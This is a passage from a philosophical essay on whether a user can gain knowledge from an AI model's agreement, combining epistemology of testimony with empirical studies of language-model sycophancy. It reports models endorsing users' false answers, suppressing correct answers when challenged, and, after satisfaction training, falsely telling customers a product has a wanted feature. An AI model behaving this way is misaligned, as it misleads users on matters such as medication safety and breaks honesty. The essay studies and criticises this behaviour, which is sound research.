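In a 2009 review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, Faulkner replies with his weaker principle, under which it is enough for somebody in the chain of testimony to know the fact. Stella got her facts from people who knew them, so she is the source of the children's belief, but the source of their knowledge is further back in the chain.

Carter and Nickel try to block this reply with a case in which nobody in the chain believes the claim. Three devout physicists with generous grants from a religious foundation each expect to show that a certain particle, whose existence would count against their faith, does not appear under ideal conditions. One of them observes it. The other two repeat the experiment as referees for *Nature* and confirm the result, which the journal publishes. None of the three comes to believe that the particle exists. Stella doesn't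 believe it either, but she teaches the result to an older class. If her pupils now know that the particle exists, they did not get this knowledge from anyone who had it.

Tyler Burge says that in cases like this the chain as a whole has the knowledge, even if no member does. Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic. They point out that people learn from instruments that know nothing, and ask why human testimony should be different.

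Faulkner treats Bertha differently from Stella. He agrees that Henry could gain knowledge from her, but only as he would from a thermometer, by having reason to think that what she says matches the facts. He calls this knowledge inductive rather than testimonial, because in the central cases of testimony people tell us what they believe. He thinks Lackey's theory as a whole describes this inductive kind of knowledge. Graham objects that Henry does no such reasoning and responds to Bertha exactly as he would if she were speaking from knowledge.

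The two sides disagree about what kind of knowledge Henry can get, but neither holds that Bertha's lying prevents him from getting any, which is what matters for Maya.

### Following the evidence or following the listener

If insincerity does not stop Stella's pupils from learning, something else must explain why Maya learns nothing from the pharmacist who wants to please her. The obvious difference is that Stella teaches the curriculum no matter who is listening, while the pharmacist tells Maya what she hopes to hear.

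Graham adapts a case from Robert Nozick that separates this difference from insincerity. A man visits his mother in hospital and tells her that his son, who has serious health problems, is fine today. The boy is fine, and the man knows it. But if the boy were ill, or even dead, the man would have kept this from her to avoid upsetting her. Graham concludes that the grandmother does not learn that the boy is fine, because she could easily have ended up with a false belief by trusting her son. Her son believed and knew what he told her, so the speaker-knowledge requirement gives no reason to deny that she learned it.

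We can run the same test on Stella by changing one thing at a time. Suppose she is still a creationist but starts telling each child whatever that child's family believes. A girl whose parents accept evolution hears the same true sentence as before, from a teacher who still doesn't believe it, but no longer learns anything from it. Now suppose Stella comes to accept evolution but still tells children what their families believe. The girl hears a sincere statement of something her teacher knows, but she still learns nothing from it, because Stella would have told her the opposite if her parents had been creationists.

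So fitting the answer to the listener stops the listener from gaining knowledge, whether or not the speaker is sincere. Maya's pharmacist lied to her, but the answer would have been just as useless to her if the pharmacist had happened to believe it.

Following a curriculum does not guarantee that a teacher's pupils gain knowledge either. Robert Audi objected to cases like Stella's that such a teacher would teach anything the school required, true or false, so her pupils do not know what she tells them unless they have some further reason to trust the school. Carter and Nickel reply that by this standard almost nothing children learn in class would count as knowledge from testimony. Still, Audi is right that obedience alone is worth little. If the school board designed its biology syllabus to suit parents' opinions, Stella would be flattering the parents indirectly by following it. Her pupils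 learn from her because she follows a syllabus based on the evidence.

An assistant that follows its user's opinion can be reliable if the user is. If a professor of pharmacology states her view on 200 pairs of medicines, gets 190 of them right, and the assistant agrees with her each time, its answers are 95% true. She has learned nothing from them, because all of their accuracy came from her. Maya therefore needs an answer that is reliable because of something other than her own opinion. Jäger and Shackel argue from the mathematics of credence that the listener's earlier view also affects whether knowledge gets across, and that the speaker's knowledge is neither enough for this nor always necessary.

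Insincerity can still do harm. Zimmerman points out that liars, flatterers and schemers vastly outnumber selfless speakers like Stella. People tend to care about the truth when they form beliefs but about other things when they decide what to say, so a listener who detects insincerity has good reason to suspect that what the speaker says doesn't reflect the facts. Maya would be right to distrust a pharmacist she caught being insincere. Whether she can reason the same way about an assistant depends on what it would mean for a machine to be insincere.

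### Lying, bullshit and honest error

A pharmacist who falsely tells Maya "yes, they're safe" may be lying, believing that the medicines interact and wanting her to believe that they don't. Or the pharmacist may have made an honest error by reading from an out-of-date table. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a third possibility, in which someone talks to make an impression without caring whether what he says is true. Frankfurt thought the bullshitter a greater enemy of truth than the liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

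A pleasing answer looks most like bullshit, since it follows the user's stance whether or not that stance is true. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks and colleagues applied Frankfurt's idea of bullshit to language models. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as distinguishing "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, in which the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his motives. An assistant that merely agrees with Maya, but sounds as if it has looked into the matter, gives a misleading impression of its motives. This is hard bullshit only if the assistant intends to give that impression.

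Bergstrom and Ogbunu, whom Liang and colleagues also discuss, avoid this difficulty. They hold that AI lacks beliefs in any meaningful sense, so they define a model's bullshit by the intentions of its designers. Liang and colleagues instead ascribe to the model itself an "effective belief", based on how it represents the world internally, and an "effective intent", based on which outcomes it favours.

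DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that models can produce bullshit without having beliefs or intentions. On his view they have neither, so they do not, strictly speaking, lie. He calls an assertion bullshit when its force is governed by the impression it will make rather than the evidence for it. He thinks training on human ratings builds this into models, because raters reward fluent, confident and courteous answers and mark down "I don't know". In one of his examples, from October 2024, a commercial model states the exact time in Tokyo. When the user asks whether it is sure and points out that it has no real-time access, the model apologises and says it should not have given a time.

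DeVilling treats the apology as honesty that needed prompting, but it could equally be more of the same fault, since the user had just told the model what to admit. His argument also relies on the claim that the ratings do not reward truth at all. That is too strong, because raters who know a subject will tend to prefer the correct answer. A sycophantic assistant is also not always indifferent to truth. It may answer Maya's open question correctly nine times out of ten and go wrong only when she reveals her own view, so if it is bullshitting, it does so only then. To decide whether this is closer to lying or to honest error, we would need to know what happens to the correct answer when she states her opinion.

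### What happens inside a model that agrees

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, each of which adds to an internal representation of the text. Researchers can use a technique called the logit lens to translate the representation at an intermediate layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. They can also copy an internal state from one run into another to see whether the answer changes.

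Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small open models multiple-choice exam questions, with and without a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's answer was always wrong, and the models picked it 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). This rate changed little whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert, but it fell when the belief was attributed to someone else ("they believe"). The 63.7% covers all questions, including ones the models would have got wrong anyway, so it overstates how often an opinion displaced a correct answer. The models were also far weaker than the assistants most people use in 2026.

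Wang and colleagues then examined the internal states of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which showed no clear preference for any answer through the first ten layers. When the user gave no opinion, a preference for the correct answer emerged at around layers 16 to 19. When the user gave one, the preference shifted to the user's answer, and the correct answer never gained a strong lead. Copying a late internal state from a run without an opinion into a run with one reduced sycophancy by 36%, which is evidence that the late layers help cause the agreement. Despite the paper's title, the model does not seem to settle on the correct answer and then override it.

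Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after the user stated a wrong opinion. In the same Llama model, the opinion began at around layer 12 to influence the position where the answer forms, but the model retrieved an answer only from layer 17 onwards. As a control, they swapped the letters on two answer options, which changed the correct letter without anyone stating an opinion. This had almost no effect before layer 17. A small set of attention heads, which move information from one part of the text to another, carried the opinion. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on plain questions.

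On this account, the user's opinion redirects the model's search for an answer before it begins. The model is then more like a person whose expectations make her misremember than one who knows the answer and hides it. But Chen and colleagues found that when the user only asked "Are you sure?", other heads suppressed the correct answer the model had already given, which is closer to concealment.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that sycophantic models usually register the user's error but agree anyway. The study compared the attention heads most active in distinguishing true from false statements with those most active in distinguishing users' correct opinions from their incorrect ones, across twelve open models. In the median model, the two sets overlapped by 67%. Disabling the shared heads in Google's Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81%,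 while its accuracy in judging factual statements barely changed. When Meta updated the 70-billion-parameter Llama from version 3.1 to 3.3, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but most of the shared heads remained. The paper uses "lying" only for a signal that separates true from false assertions, and makes no claim about conscious knowledge or intent.

The comparison alone does not show that models register an error and "agree anyway". It averages over many prompts, and at a sycophancy rate of 28%, Gemma-2-2B presumably disagreed with the user in most of them. The error signal might be strong only when the model disagrees. Disabling the heads made the model agree more often, which fits this reading as well as it fits Pandey's. The two studies could also both be right, because detecting an error in a claim is different from retrieving the correct alternative.

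Liang and colleagues measure the gap between a model's statements and its own estimates with what they call the Bullshit Index. For each statement they take p, the probability the model gives to its being true when they put it as a multiple-choice question, and y, which is 1 if the model tells the user that it is true and 0 if the model says that it is false. The index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q)).

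Here μ₁ is the average p of the statements the model affirms, μ₀ the average p of those it denies, σ the standard deviation of p, q the share of statements it affirms, and r the correlation between the model's estimates and its answers.

Suppose an assistant discusses 100 pairs of medicines and estimates the probability that a pair is safe at 0.9 for half of them and 0.1 for the rest. If it calls the first half safe and the rest unsafe, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it always says the opposite, r is −1 and the index is still 0, because a systematic liar's statements depend on its estimates as closely as an honest speaker's do. Now suppose it calls the first 50 pairs safe, and also calls 30 of the others safe because it gives in to users. Then μ₁ is 0.6, μ₀ is 0.1, σ is 0.4 and q is 0.8, so r and the index are both 0.5.

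Liang and colleagues studied the effect of training for user satisfaction in a simulated shop, where the customer wanted a product with a particular feature. When Llama-3-8b had been told that the cheapest product lacked the feature, it claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% after. When it had no information either way, it made the claim in 20.9% of cases before and 84.5% after. They conclude that the training mainly made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. The customers had revealed a wish rather than an opinion, but the definition of sycophancy covers both.

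The index can miss sycophancy. If most users are right, an assistant that merely agrees with them will mostly affirm statements that it also rates as probable, so it will look sincere on the index. The estimate p is also just another answer from the model, in a different format. When p and y disagree, the model's outputs are inconsistent, but we can't tell from this which of them, if either, expresses a belief.

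Evidence from inside a model needs similar care. If researchers can read the correct answer off an internal state, the model contains that information but may not use it. Experiments in which changing the state changes the answer are stronger evidence, because they show that the model uses the information. Many philosophers would ask more of a belief, for instance that it guide behaviour across many different tasks and respond to new evidence, which these studies hardly test. If Chen and colleagues are right, whatever comes closest to the model's belief may also have shifted towards the user's view during the conversation.

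We can still call an answer insincere in a thin sense if it differs from the model's own assessment, which we can check by asking an open question, without a theory of machine belief. The inner mechanism matters to anyone who wants to build a detector for sycophantic answers or decide whether "lie" is a fair word. It does not change what Maya can learn from a bare "yes", because the answer followed her opinion whether that opinion made the model hide the correct answer or fail to retrieve it.

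### Agreement without grounds

Lackey's replacement for the knowledge rule concerns the speaker's grounds rather than her beliefs. A speaker should assert something only if it is reasonable for her to believe it, and she should assert it at least partly for that reason. Stella meets both conditions, because the evidence makes evolution reasonable for her to believe and she teaches it because of that evidence. An assistant that confirms Maya's true belief may meet the first condition in an extended sense, since its training data included plenty of pharmacology supporting the answer. It fails the second if it would have agreed with her even without that support. In this sense, even a knowledgeable speaker agrees without grounds if her grounds played no part in what she said.

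Another of Lackey's cases, which *Knowledge and Assertion* quotes, shows why listeners want more than a true statement from a speaker who knows. Matilda, a doctor, correctly tells her patient Derek that he has pancreatic cancer. She knows this only from a reliable colleague, who had no time to explain the test results or her reasoning. Lackey grants that Matilda knows the diagnosis, but thinks she is in no position to assert it to Derek. If he asks what the tests found, she can only say that a colleague told her the diagnosis. An assistant that merely agrees with Maya is in a worse position, because if she asked why it thought so, the accurate answer would be that she had said so herself.

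In practice the assistant will give reasons if she asks. If she can check them, as she could a passage from the package leaflet, she can rely on them. But the assistant gave them after its verdict, and if she had held the opposite opinion, it might have found reasons for that too.

Praise can lack grounds in the same way. Suppose Maya writes a letter of complaint to the pharmacy, and the assistant calls it powerful and fair. The grounds for this praise would be features of the letter, such as the dates it gives and a request that the pharmacy can meet. The praise lacks grounds if the assistant would have given it to any letter that Maya was visibly proud of. In that case, the assistant may have no hidden assessment that the praise contradicts. When Pandey's models agreed with users on contested opinions, they used many of the same attention heads as before, but the signal was unrelated to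 the one that separates true statements from false ones. A model with no assessment of the letter is not lying when it praises the letter, but Maya still cannot use the praise to decide whether to send it.

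## Would the assistant have said the same if the claim were false?

If Maya's medicines are safe to take together, an honest "yes" looks the same as a sycophantic one. To tell them apart, we have to ask what the assistant would have said if the medicines interacted. Epistemologists have several ways of asking this, which give different answers in some of Maya's cases.

### Sensitivity and safety

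A test that goes back to Robert Nozick, applied to testimony, counts a statement as sensitive if the speaker would not have made it had it been false. To use it on Maya's assistant, we imagine the most similar situation in which her two medicines interact, keep her question and opinion the same, and work out what the assistant would say. If she asked an open question and the assistant drew on the published pharmacology, it would have warned her, so its actual "yes" was sensitive. If she wrote that she was fairly sure, and the assistant agrees with anyone who is fairly sure, it would still have said "yes", so its answer was insensitive even though it was true.

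The assumption that Maya's opinion stays fixed can be wrong. Perhaps she is fairly sure because her doctor went through her medicines with her. If the medicines had interacted, the doctor would have told her, she would have held the opposite opinion, and the assistant would have agreed with that opinion instead. Its agreement is then sensitive after all, but only because it repeats what the doctor already told her.

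Sensitivity also rules out too much. Suppose the two medicines could realistically interact only through a mechanism that nobody has discovered. Even the most careful pharmacist would then have called them safe if they interacted. Her statement is therefore insensitive, and by this test Maya cannot learn from her, which is hard to accept.

Many philosophers therefore prefer a safety test, which a belief passes if it could not easily have been false. In Graham's account of testimonial knowledge, a true belief has a safe basis if every belief the person forms on that basis in nearby possible situations is also true. An undiscovered interaction between two well-studied drugs is a remote possibility, so a belief based on the careful pharmacist's word is safe.

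Graham's wording covers whatever belief the person would have formed on the same basis, not only the one she actually formed. This matters because the chemistry of two particular drugs could not easily have been different. If we asked only whether this one belief could easily have been false, every true belief about drug chemistry would be safe, including one based on the colour of the packaging. Maya's belief is unsafe because the shop sells a dozen cold remedies, and she could easily have picked up one that does interact with her tablet, felt just as sure about it, and received the same "yes".

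Suppose that nothing on the shop's shelves interacts with Maya's tablet. The agreeable assistant would still have confirmed anything, so its answer is insensitive, but it could not easily have misled her about a cold remedy. Graham's account seems to imply that Maya knows her medicines are safe together. This looks too generous, because she is protected only by what the shop happens to stock, and would have been equally well protected if she had asked nobody. Safety seems necessary for knowledge, but it's doubtful that a source has helped her to know something just because her belief is safe.

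### Almost a Liar

The father at the hospital bedside knew that his son was fine but could not pass the knowledge on. *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman, 2019) quotes Jennifer Lackey's case Almost a Liar, in which the speaker's motive is commercial instead of kind. Jill tells Phil that she saw an orca while out boating, and she did. She is very reliable about whales, and Phil has good reasons to trust her and none to doubt her. But Jill wants to promote a whale-watching business, and she would have told him that she had seen an orca even if she hadn't.

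So Phil does not know that there was an orca, although he heard it from a witness who does.

Graham and Bachman distinguish this case from a variant that Stephen Wright presents as the same example. In Wright's version, the speaker knows the fact but says it only because it suits her for the listener to believe it. As Graham and Bachman read the case, Jill says what she says because she saw the whale, and her commercial motive doesn't influence what she says that day.

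The same difference can arise with assistants. One assistant might agree with Maya because she stated her view, even though the relevant pharmacology was in its training data. It resembles Wright's speaker, and its reply is a pleasing answer. Another might retrieve the pharmacology, find that the medicines are safe and say so, as it would have if she had not stated her view. By the definition used here, that is not a pleasing answer, because the sycophantic tendency did not produce it. But if the assistant would still have agreed with her had the pharmacology contradicted her, Maya is in Phil's position. A tendency to please can therefore undermine an assistant's honest agreement as well as its flattery.

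Christopher Peacocke makes a similar point about methods with his astrologist example. Mary sometimes finds out whether it is raining by looking out of the window and sometimes by consulting an astrological table with the curtains drawn. Today she looked out of the window and saw that it was raining. She tells a friend so on the telephone, but the friend does not come to know it, because Mary would have been just as ready to report what the table said. If an assistant sometimes searches the medical literature and sometimes goes along with the user, Maya is in the same position as the friend, unless she can tell from the reply which it did.

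This kind of failure does not require a motive. In an example from Fred Dretske, George can recognise a Médoc by taste and knows that Médocs are Bordeaux wines, but he wrongly believes that Chianti is a Bordeaux too. After drinking a Médoc at dinner, he tells a friend that he had Bordeaux. George knows this and does not want to mislead his friend, but he would have said the same if he had drunk a Chianti. Dretske concludes that the friend cannot learn from him that he drank Bordeaux. Someone who thinks that assistants give too much weight to users' opinions, without seeking approval, can see them as more like George than Jill.

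Other people can sometimes make up for an unsafe speaker. Sanford Goldberg has argued that a listener can gain knowledge through testimony that is itself unsafe. Madison recounts that Lackey and Charlie Pelling both criticised Goldberg's two examples, though Pelling then offered his own for the same conclusion. For example, Maya might read the assistant's "yes" aloud to her sister, a pharmacist who would have interrupted had it been wrong. The assistant would have said "yes" to anything, but Maya could not easily have ended up with a false belief. This makes Goldberg's view attractive, but Maya may have learned from her sister's silence rather than from the assistant.

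A reliable source can also fail to give someone knowledge because of its surroundings. In a case of Lackey's that Graham uses, Pierre arrives in Chicago and asks the nearest passer-by, Zoe, for directions. She knows the way and would not mislead him, but she is the only reliable person in a district full of liars and incompetents. Pierre doesn't gain knowledge from her, because he could easily have asked someone unreliable instead. Maya would be in much the same position if an app passed her question to one of several models without telling her which, and only one was candid.

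Whether Pierre's method was safe depends on how we describe it. If we describe it as "asking Zoe", it would hardly ever have given him a false belief, but if we describe it as "asking the nearest passer-by", it would have done so all the time.

### Which process did Maya use?

According to process reliabilism, the theory that Alvin Goldman made famous, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. But we can describe the process behind any belief more or less narrowly, and the share of true beliefs depends on the description. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

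Zimmerman objects to Lackey that whether a process counts as reliable depends on how it is described. In the example, Helen, who is normally reliable, mistakenly tells Fred that her friend Lucy is an expert on birds, and Fred believes what Lucy then tells him about albatrosses. His process was highly unreliable if it is described as trusting Lucy about birds, but highly reliable if it is described as trusting people on subjects where Helen calls them experts. Lackey says that Fred's belief is unjustified, and Zimmerman asks why she should get to choose the description that mentions only Lucy and birds.

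Maya's process could be described as asking this assistant, asking it after stating a view, or asking it after stating a false view. The verdict can differ widely depending on the description, as measurements of how models respond to pressure show. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) had seven models choose between four answers to a question. A user then suggested a fifth answer, which was always wrong, and the model could keep its choice or switch. On questions about medical treatment, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 switched to the user's wrong answer 11.5% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 switched 47.0% of the time.

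Suppose 100 users each suggest an answer to such a question, and half of them are right. Suppose also that both models accept every correct suggestion, and accept wrong ones at the rates Guo and colleagues measured. GPT-5.4 then endorses about 56 suggestions, 50 of them correct, so believing its endorsements is about 90% reliable. For Qwen 2.5 the figure is 68%. If 80 of the 100 users are right, the figures rise to 97% and 89%, although neither model has changed. For users who suggest a wrong answer, every endorsement from either model is wrong.

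The last description is too narrow because it includes whether the user was right. Every endorsement of a false view then comes out as totally unreliable and every endorsement of a true view as perfectly reliable, so we would learn nothing from reliability beyond whether the belief was true. "Asking this assistant" is too broad because it mixes conversations in which the user stated an opinion with conversations in which the user didn't. A sensible rule is to include whatever changes the assistant's answers and leave out whether the claim is true. On that rule, Maya's process includes the fact that she stated a view but not the day of the week.

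Under this rule, the description must still include the subject, since GPT-5.4 gave way on 7.1% of economics questions and 20.4% of business questions. It must also include how settled the model's answer was. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave way on 9.9% of economics questions overall, but on 77.2% of those where its answers had varied when Guo and colleagues asked the same question repeatedly. A user who disagrees with this model about economics will usually find that it keeps its answer. But on a question where its answers vary, it will give way about three times out of four, and the conversation may not show her that she has asked such a question.

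The description should also include the assistant's manner. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to give warmer responses and compared each with its original version on consequential tasks. The instructions for rewriting the training examples, given in the 2025 preprint, were to add warmth and keep every factual detail the same. The warm models' error rates were still 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and performance suffered most when users expressed vulnerability.

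These are large differences. If an original model got 10% of its answers wrong, its warm version would get 20% to 40% wrong. In an announcement of the study, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) described the warm chatbots as up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. These figures are relative changes, not percentage points. If a model validated 20% of false beliefs and then became 40% more likely to do so, it would validate 28% of them, not 60%.

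The comparison shows that training for warmth can cause errors, since each pair of models differed only in that training. A friendly assistant could still be as accurate as a curt one if its developer also trained it for accuracy. But if Maya asks a warm assistant about her medicines while she is worried and unwell, its average accuracy over all users may overstate how reliable it is for her.

### Measuring how far answers follow the user

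To find out whether an assistant's answers depend on the user's stance, researchers can change the stance, keep the subject the same and compare the answers. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, do this with degrees of belief. They wrote 349 claims about the world and had language models generate 32 prompts for each, ranging from sceptical to credulous. They put these to 18 models. Two further models then read every prompt and every response and estimated what a person who expressed that attitude would consider a fair bet on the claim. This gives one credence for the user, v, and one for the answer, c. For each claim, Botas and colleagues fit a line

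logit(c) = α + β × logit(v),

where logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x). The constant α absorbs how plausible the model finds the claim to begin with, and the slope β shows how much the answer moves when the user's stance moves. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100. At a score of 0 the answers ignore the user's stance, and at 100 they move as far as it does.

Suppose an assistant's answer expresses a credence of 0.10 in a claim when the user is neutral, and the next user sounds 90% sure the claim is true. The expressed credence would rise to about 0.17 with a score of 28, and to 0.34 with a score of 70. The assistant doesn't endorse the claim in either case, so a test that only counted reversals would miss both shifts. Maya might still notice that the warning had gone from firm to mild.

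In August 2026, the conversational scores of the leading models ran from 1 for Claude Fable 5, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0, to 28 for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7, Grok 4.6 scored 14 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16. All the models did worse when the user set a task that took the claim for granted instead of discussing it. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19, Gemini 3.7 Flash to 65 and GLM-5.2 to 70. Accepting a premise is often harmless, as when someone wants talking points for a debate, so Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth clearly mattered to the user or the stakes were high. If Maya asked for a daily schedule with both medicines at breakfast, that would be such a task. An assistant might write the schedule without a warning, even if it would have warned her had she asked whether the combination was safe.

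The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores. It hardly changed when Botas and colleagues replaced the judging models or varied the set of claims. But every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on conversational prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, a gap larger than the entire score of several leading models. The judging models' estimates of the credence expressed in an answer also agreed only fairly well with human readers' estimates, with a typical correlation of 0.77.

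An assistant can also get a good Pander Score while being completely insensitive to the truth. If it called every pair of medicines safe, whatever the user thought, it would score 0. The score measures only whether the answer depends on the user, but sensitivity requires the answer to depend on the facts. Maya needs an assistant that does well on both, so she would want to see its accuracy alongside its score.

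Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, push the model in both directions and need no judges. They append a remark such as "I think maybe it's A" to a question, or its opposite, and require a one-word answer. For a chosen answer, such as "yes", the score is

S = log₁₀[(P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ)],

where P₊ is the share of prompts on which the model gives that answer when the remark favours it, P₋ is the share when the remark opposes it, and τ is one millionth, added to avoid division by zero. If a model says "yes" 80% of the time when nudged towards it and 40% of the time when nudged away, S is 0.3. A score of 1 means that it gives the answer ten times as often when the user favours it.

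Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on personal conflicts, choices between two written responses, and debating questions. On the conflicts, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which means Mistral's model gave the favoured verdict about three times as often. On the debating questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly below zero, so it leaned against the user. Scores generally rose as the user sounded more certain. Remarks phrased as commands had the strongest and most consistent effect, though a model that follows a command may be obeying rather than agreeing.

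Very high scores on this scale need careful interpretation. Mistral's model scored 5.97 in one condition when choosing between responses. With 500 prompts per dataset, a score that high is possible only if the model never picked the chosen response when nudged away from it, and the score then depends mainly on the value of τ. If τ were 0.001, the same answers would score about 3.

Bhalla and Gligorić also tried to reduce sycophancy. Telling models not to be sycophantic worked unreliably and made some of them worse. Worked examples in which the model considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite were more successful, and brought most models' scores close to zero. This is close to having the model run the sensitivity test on itself, but with the user's opinion changed instead of the facts.

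In moral disputes, researchers can test this by presenting the same conflict from each side. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's consensus was that none of these writers was at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the wrongdoer's side, and eleven models judged both versions. On average, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

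Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and September 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models. The 48% may also include some reasonable leniency, because a wrongdoer tells the story in his own favour and the model has only his account. But if a person asks such a model whether she was unfair to her brother and it reassures her, it might have reassured her brother too if he had asked.

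Asking an open question is the obvious precaution, but it works only if the assistant has no other way of telling what the user thinks. Maya may ask neutrally whether her two medicines are safe together, but an assistant that keeps a memory of earlier conversations may have stored her complaint last week about a pharmacist who fusses over nothing. It could then infer her stance even though she left it out of the question. Botas and colleagues tested only single prompts. They cite a 2025 paper on this limitation by Jain and colleagues, whose title states its finding: *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. SWAY has the same limitation because it uses one-word answers to single prompts, so both scores may underestimate how far an assistant goes along with a user after months of conversations.

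### When following the user is correct

An assistant is sometimes right to move towards the user's opinion, because that opinion can be evidence, but all these measures count such movement as a fault. If Maya were a pharmacist, her saying that the medicines are safe would be a good reason to think so. Even as a layperson she may have read the leaflet or asked her doctor, and people who say they are fairly sure are presumably right more often than people who guess. How far the assistant should move depends on how much more often people hold such an opinion when it is true than when it is false, and for some topics the difference is large.

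The objection is strongest where users know more than the assistant. Maya knows best whether the tablet made her dizzy last winter, and an assistant that gave her report no weight would be useless. The objection is weaker for claims about the interaction itself, because pharmacologists have written about it at length and a stranger's unsupported opinion should hardly move a well-read assistant. Botas and colleagues chose claims of this second kind and removed prompts that contained new evidence, so a high score on their test is hard to defend as proper attention to the user.

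Shapira and colleagues see factual sycophancy as ordinary updating that gives users too much weight, and they have evidence that models respond to the quality of a source. They told models that a source had been right on a given percentage of previous questions, and the models followed its wrong answer more often as the percentage rose. The models also tended to prefer credible sources to users, even when the two backed different wrong answers in the same prompt, where a model that only flattered would have sided with the user.

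They also set a fair standard for judging such changes. Whether a model was right to revise its answer depends on the support it had at the time, not on whether the new answer turned out to be true, because even good evidence can support a false answer. So if the assistant drops a warning merely because Maya sounds confident, it has made a mistake even if her medicines are safe.

By this standard, models are still too easily persuaded. Most of them gave a user's report of a lookup tool's answer almost as much weight as an answer directly from the tool. If Maya wrote that an online interaction checker had cleared her medicines, the assistant might treat her report almost as if it had run the check itself, although she could have misread the result or typed in the wrong drug.

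Guo and colleagues try to separate the two kinds of deference by how consistent the model's answers were beforehand. They put each question to a model 50 or 100 times and calculated the entropy of its answers, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of runs that gave a particular answer. H is 0 if every run gives the same answer and 1 if the runs divide equally between two answers. When a model with H = 0 then changes its answer to agree with the user, they call it pure sycophancy, because the model showed no uncertainty that could explain the change. When H is above 0, they attribute the change to uncertainty.

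Uncertain models did give in more often. On diagnosis questions, they gave in at an average rate of 29.0% when their answers had been unanimous and 39.6% when their answers had varied. On economics questions, the rates were 10.1% and 37.6%. Guo and colleagues also found that models yielded more to plausible suggestions and to users who appeared to be experts, as a reasonable person would. Wang and colleagues had found almost no effect of claimed expertise in seven small models, so the effect may depend on the model or on how the user shows expertise.

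Despite the paper's title, most of the yielding that Guo and colleagues observed was sycophancy by their own definition. The models gave in on 31.3% of all diagnosis questions, and excluding those where they had been uncertain lowers this only to 29.0%. The rate also fell by two to three percentage points on the other three sets of questions. Uncertainty explains little of the average rate, although it greatly affects some models on some questions.

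Their dividing line is also debatable. A model that gives the same wrong answer 100 times has good reason to listen to a user who knows better. Uncertainty also does not justify accepting any answer the user suggests, just as a doctor who hesitates between two diagnoses should not adopt a third because the patient mentions it. Keeping the claim fixed and varying who makes it is more informative. Shapira and colleagues did this when they compared users with neutral third parties. An unknown user and an unknown third party provide about equally good evidence, so the extra weight that models gave the user is a reasonable estimate of how much of the deference is sycophantic.

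A test that only counts agreement with users can also make a stubborn model look honest. Shapira and colleagues tried instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. These made models less likely to follow users, but also less likely to follow reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the leading models they tested).

Even an assistant that gave Maya's opinion the right weight could leave her without knowledge. Suppose the published evidence on her two medicines is thin, and the assistant is undecided until her confidence reasonably leads it to answer "yes". It has made no error, but it would have given the same answer if the medicines had interacted and she had been equally confident. Its answer is therefore no more sensitive than George's remark about the wine. A doctor who lets a patient's certainty settle a close question may be acting sensibly,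 but the patient would be mistaken to think that the doctor had independently confirmed her view.

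## How much evidence is an assistant's agreement?

An assistant's "yes" can give Maya some support for her belief even when it falls short of independent confirmation. How much support depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the assistant would agree with her if she is right divided by the probability that it would agree if she is wrong. If the assistant is equally likely to agree in both cases, the ratio is 1 and its agreement is no evidence.

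### What a single "yes" is worth

Bayes' rule describes how a reasonable person changes her credence when she gets new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses this rule as a benchmark for how people should revise their beliefs about AI. Under the rule, the order in which evidence arrives does not matter.

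Suppose Maya's credence that her medicines are safe to take together is 0.6, so her odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Suppose also that a frank assistant, which ignores her opinion, agrees with her with probability 0.9 if she is right and 0.1 if she is wrong. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, which raises her odds to 13.5 and her credence to about 0.93.

Now suppose the assistant agrees automatically in 60% of conversations and is frank in the rest, and Maya can't tell which kind she is having. If she is right, it agrees with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. If she is wrong, it agrees with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. The likelihood ratio is 0.96/0.64 = 1.5, so her odds rise to 2.25 and her credence rises only to 0.69.

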